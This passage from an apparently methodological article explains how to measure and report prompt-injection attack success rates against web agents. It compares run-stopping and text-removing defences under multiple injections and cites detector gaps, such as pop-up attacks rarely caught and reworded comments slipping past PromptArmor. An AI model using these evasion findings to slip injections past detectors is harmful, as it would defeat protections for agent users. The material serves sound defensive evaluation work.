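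The researchers also found that each attack on GitHub either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would give mixed results in about 91% of such sets. Uniform results across many attacks therefore suggest that most of the true rates were close to 0% or 100%. The pooled results are more informative than any one set of five, but they can't show which attack might be an exception.

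### Why a second injection can help one defence and hurt another

The number of injections in a run also affects how good a defence looks. Suppose a detector checks everything before the agent acts and has an 80% chance of catching each injection, independently of the others. One developer stops the run as soon as the detector flags anything. Another removes each detected injection and lets the agent continue.

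| Defence and failure | One injection | Two injections |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the run: detects nothing | 20% | 4% |
| Removes injections: leaves at least one | 20% | 36% |

Both defences use the same detector, which catches 80% of injections, so they look equally good when tested with one injection. With two, the defence that stops the run fails only if the detector misses both, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The defence that removes injections fails if the detector misses either one, which happens 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

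These are failures of detection, and an injection that gets through may still not fool the agent. If half of the injections that get through fool it, and their effects are independent, each defence leaves an ASR of 10% with one injection. With two, the ASR falls to 3% if the defence stops the run and rises to 19% if it removes injections. A concurrent-injection test would therefore strongly favour stopping the run, even though both defences would score the same on a single-injection test.

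The advantage of stopping mostly disappears if the agent meets the injections one after the other. The agent may act on the recall notice before it opens the page with the pop-up, so detecting the pop-up comes too late. With the same rates, the ASR for the defence that stops the run would be 11%, almost the same as with one injection. An evaluator who puts two injections on one page and finds an ASR of 3% shouldn't assume that the result applies to attacks spread across a task.

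Detections may not be independent either. If two payloads have similar wording, the detector may catch both or neither. In the extreme case, where it catches either every injection in a run or none, both defences fail 20% of the time, however many injections the run contains. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for web agents in *WAInjectBench* and found large differences between kinds of attack. A combination of five text detectors, which flagged an item if any of the five did, caught 98% of the malicious interface text from one attack, 61% of the malicious comments from another and 1% of the text from a pop-up attack. A detector with an average detection rate of 80% could therefore catch most kinds of attack every time and a few kinds never.

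An attacker can also target the blind spots. When the researchers rewrote the malicious comments to remove explicit instructions but keep the attack's purpose, the share caught by one detector, PromptArmor, fell from 70% to 36%.

False alarms accumulate in the same way as attacks. The combined detector raised a false alarm on 2.48% of text segments from harmless comments and issue reports. The pages in this sample averaged 6.7 segments. If the false alarms are independent, the detector would flag at least one segment on 15.5% of pages, since 1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7 = 0.155. An agent that read five such pages per run would encounter at least one false alarm in 57% of runs. The true figures could be lower if the same few pages cause most of the false alarms.

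With each false alarm, a defence that removes suspicious text would lose one comment, while a defence that stops the run would lose the user's task. Most pages contain no attack, so these losses would mainly affect ordinary work. If this false-alarm rate applied to the whole web archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, an agent would stop at about 19,000 harmless pages for each page that contains an injection. Liu and colleagues eliminated the false alarms by requiring a majority of the five detectors to agree, but this reduced the average share of malicious text caught from 31% to 6%.

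### What to report with the number

A reader can interpret an ASR only if the evaluator describes the test that produced it. The entries below describe a test of the kettle shop, and the results are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit injected | One false recall notice (A) in a product description; one false delivery claim (B) in a pop-up |
| Number per run | None, one or both |
| Exposure | The agent read A in 60 of 100 runs with A alone, B in 90 of 100 with B alone, and both in 55 of 100 with both |
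| Clean rate | Wrong order in 4 of 100 clean runs |
| Attempts | One fixed wording per injection, written before the test and not revised |
| Result for each attack | Wrong order in 30 of 100 runs with A alone and 41 of 100 with B alone |
| Result for each combination | Wrong order in 58 of 100 runs with both |

The entry for the unit should also give the number of copies, if a run contains more than one.

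A report should give separate counts for exposure, including the number of runs in which the agent encountered both injections and the number of any excluded trials, which DoomArena's paper leaves out. For defended agents, it should also state whether the defence stopped the run or removed text, and how often it did either in runs without an attack.

The entry for attempts should cover the attacker's knowledge as well as the number of tries. A payload that an evaluator wrote in one try and a payload revised over 320 rounds may each appear once in the final test, but they represent very different attackers. For a revised payload, the report should state who or what revised it, what feedback was available, and whether the success rate was measured during the search or in fresh runs afterwards.

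Counts are more useful than percentages alone because they let readers calculate the uncertainty. They also let readers weight the attacks to suit their own agents. Someone whose agent reads product descriptions but blocks pop-ups can use the result for A and ignore the other two. If the evaluator publishes only the average over all attacked runs, 43% in this example, that person can't recover the 30% that applies to their agent.
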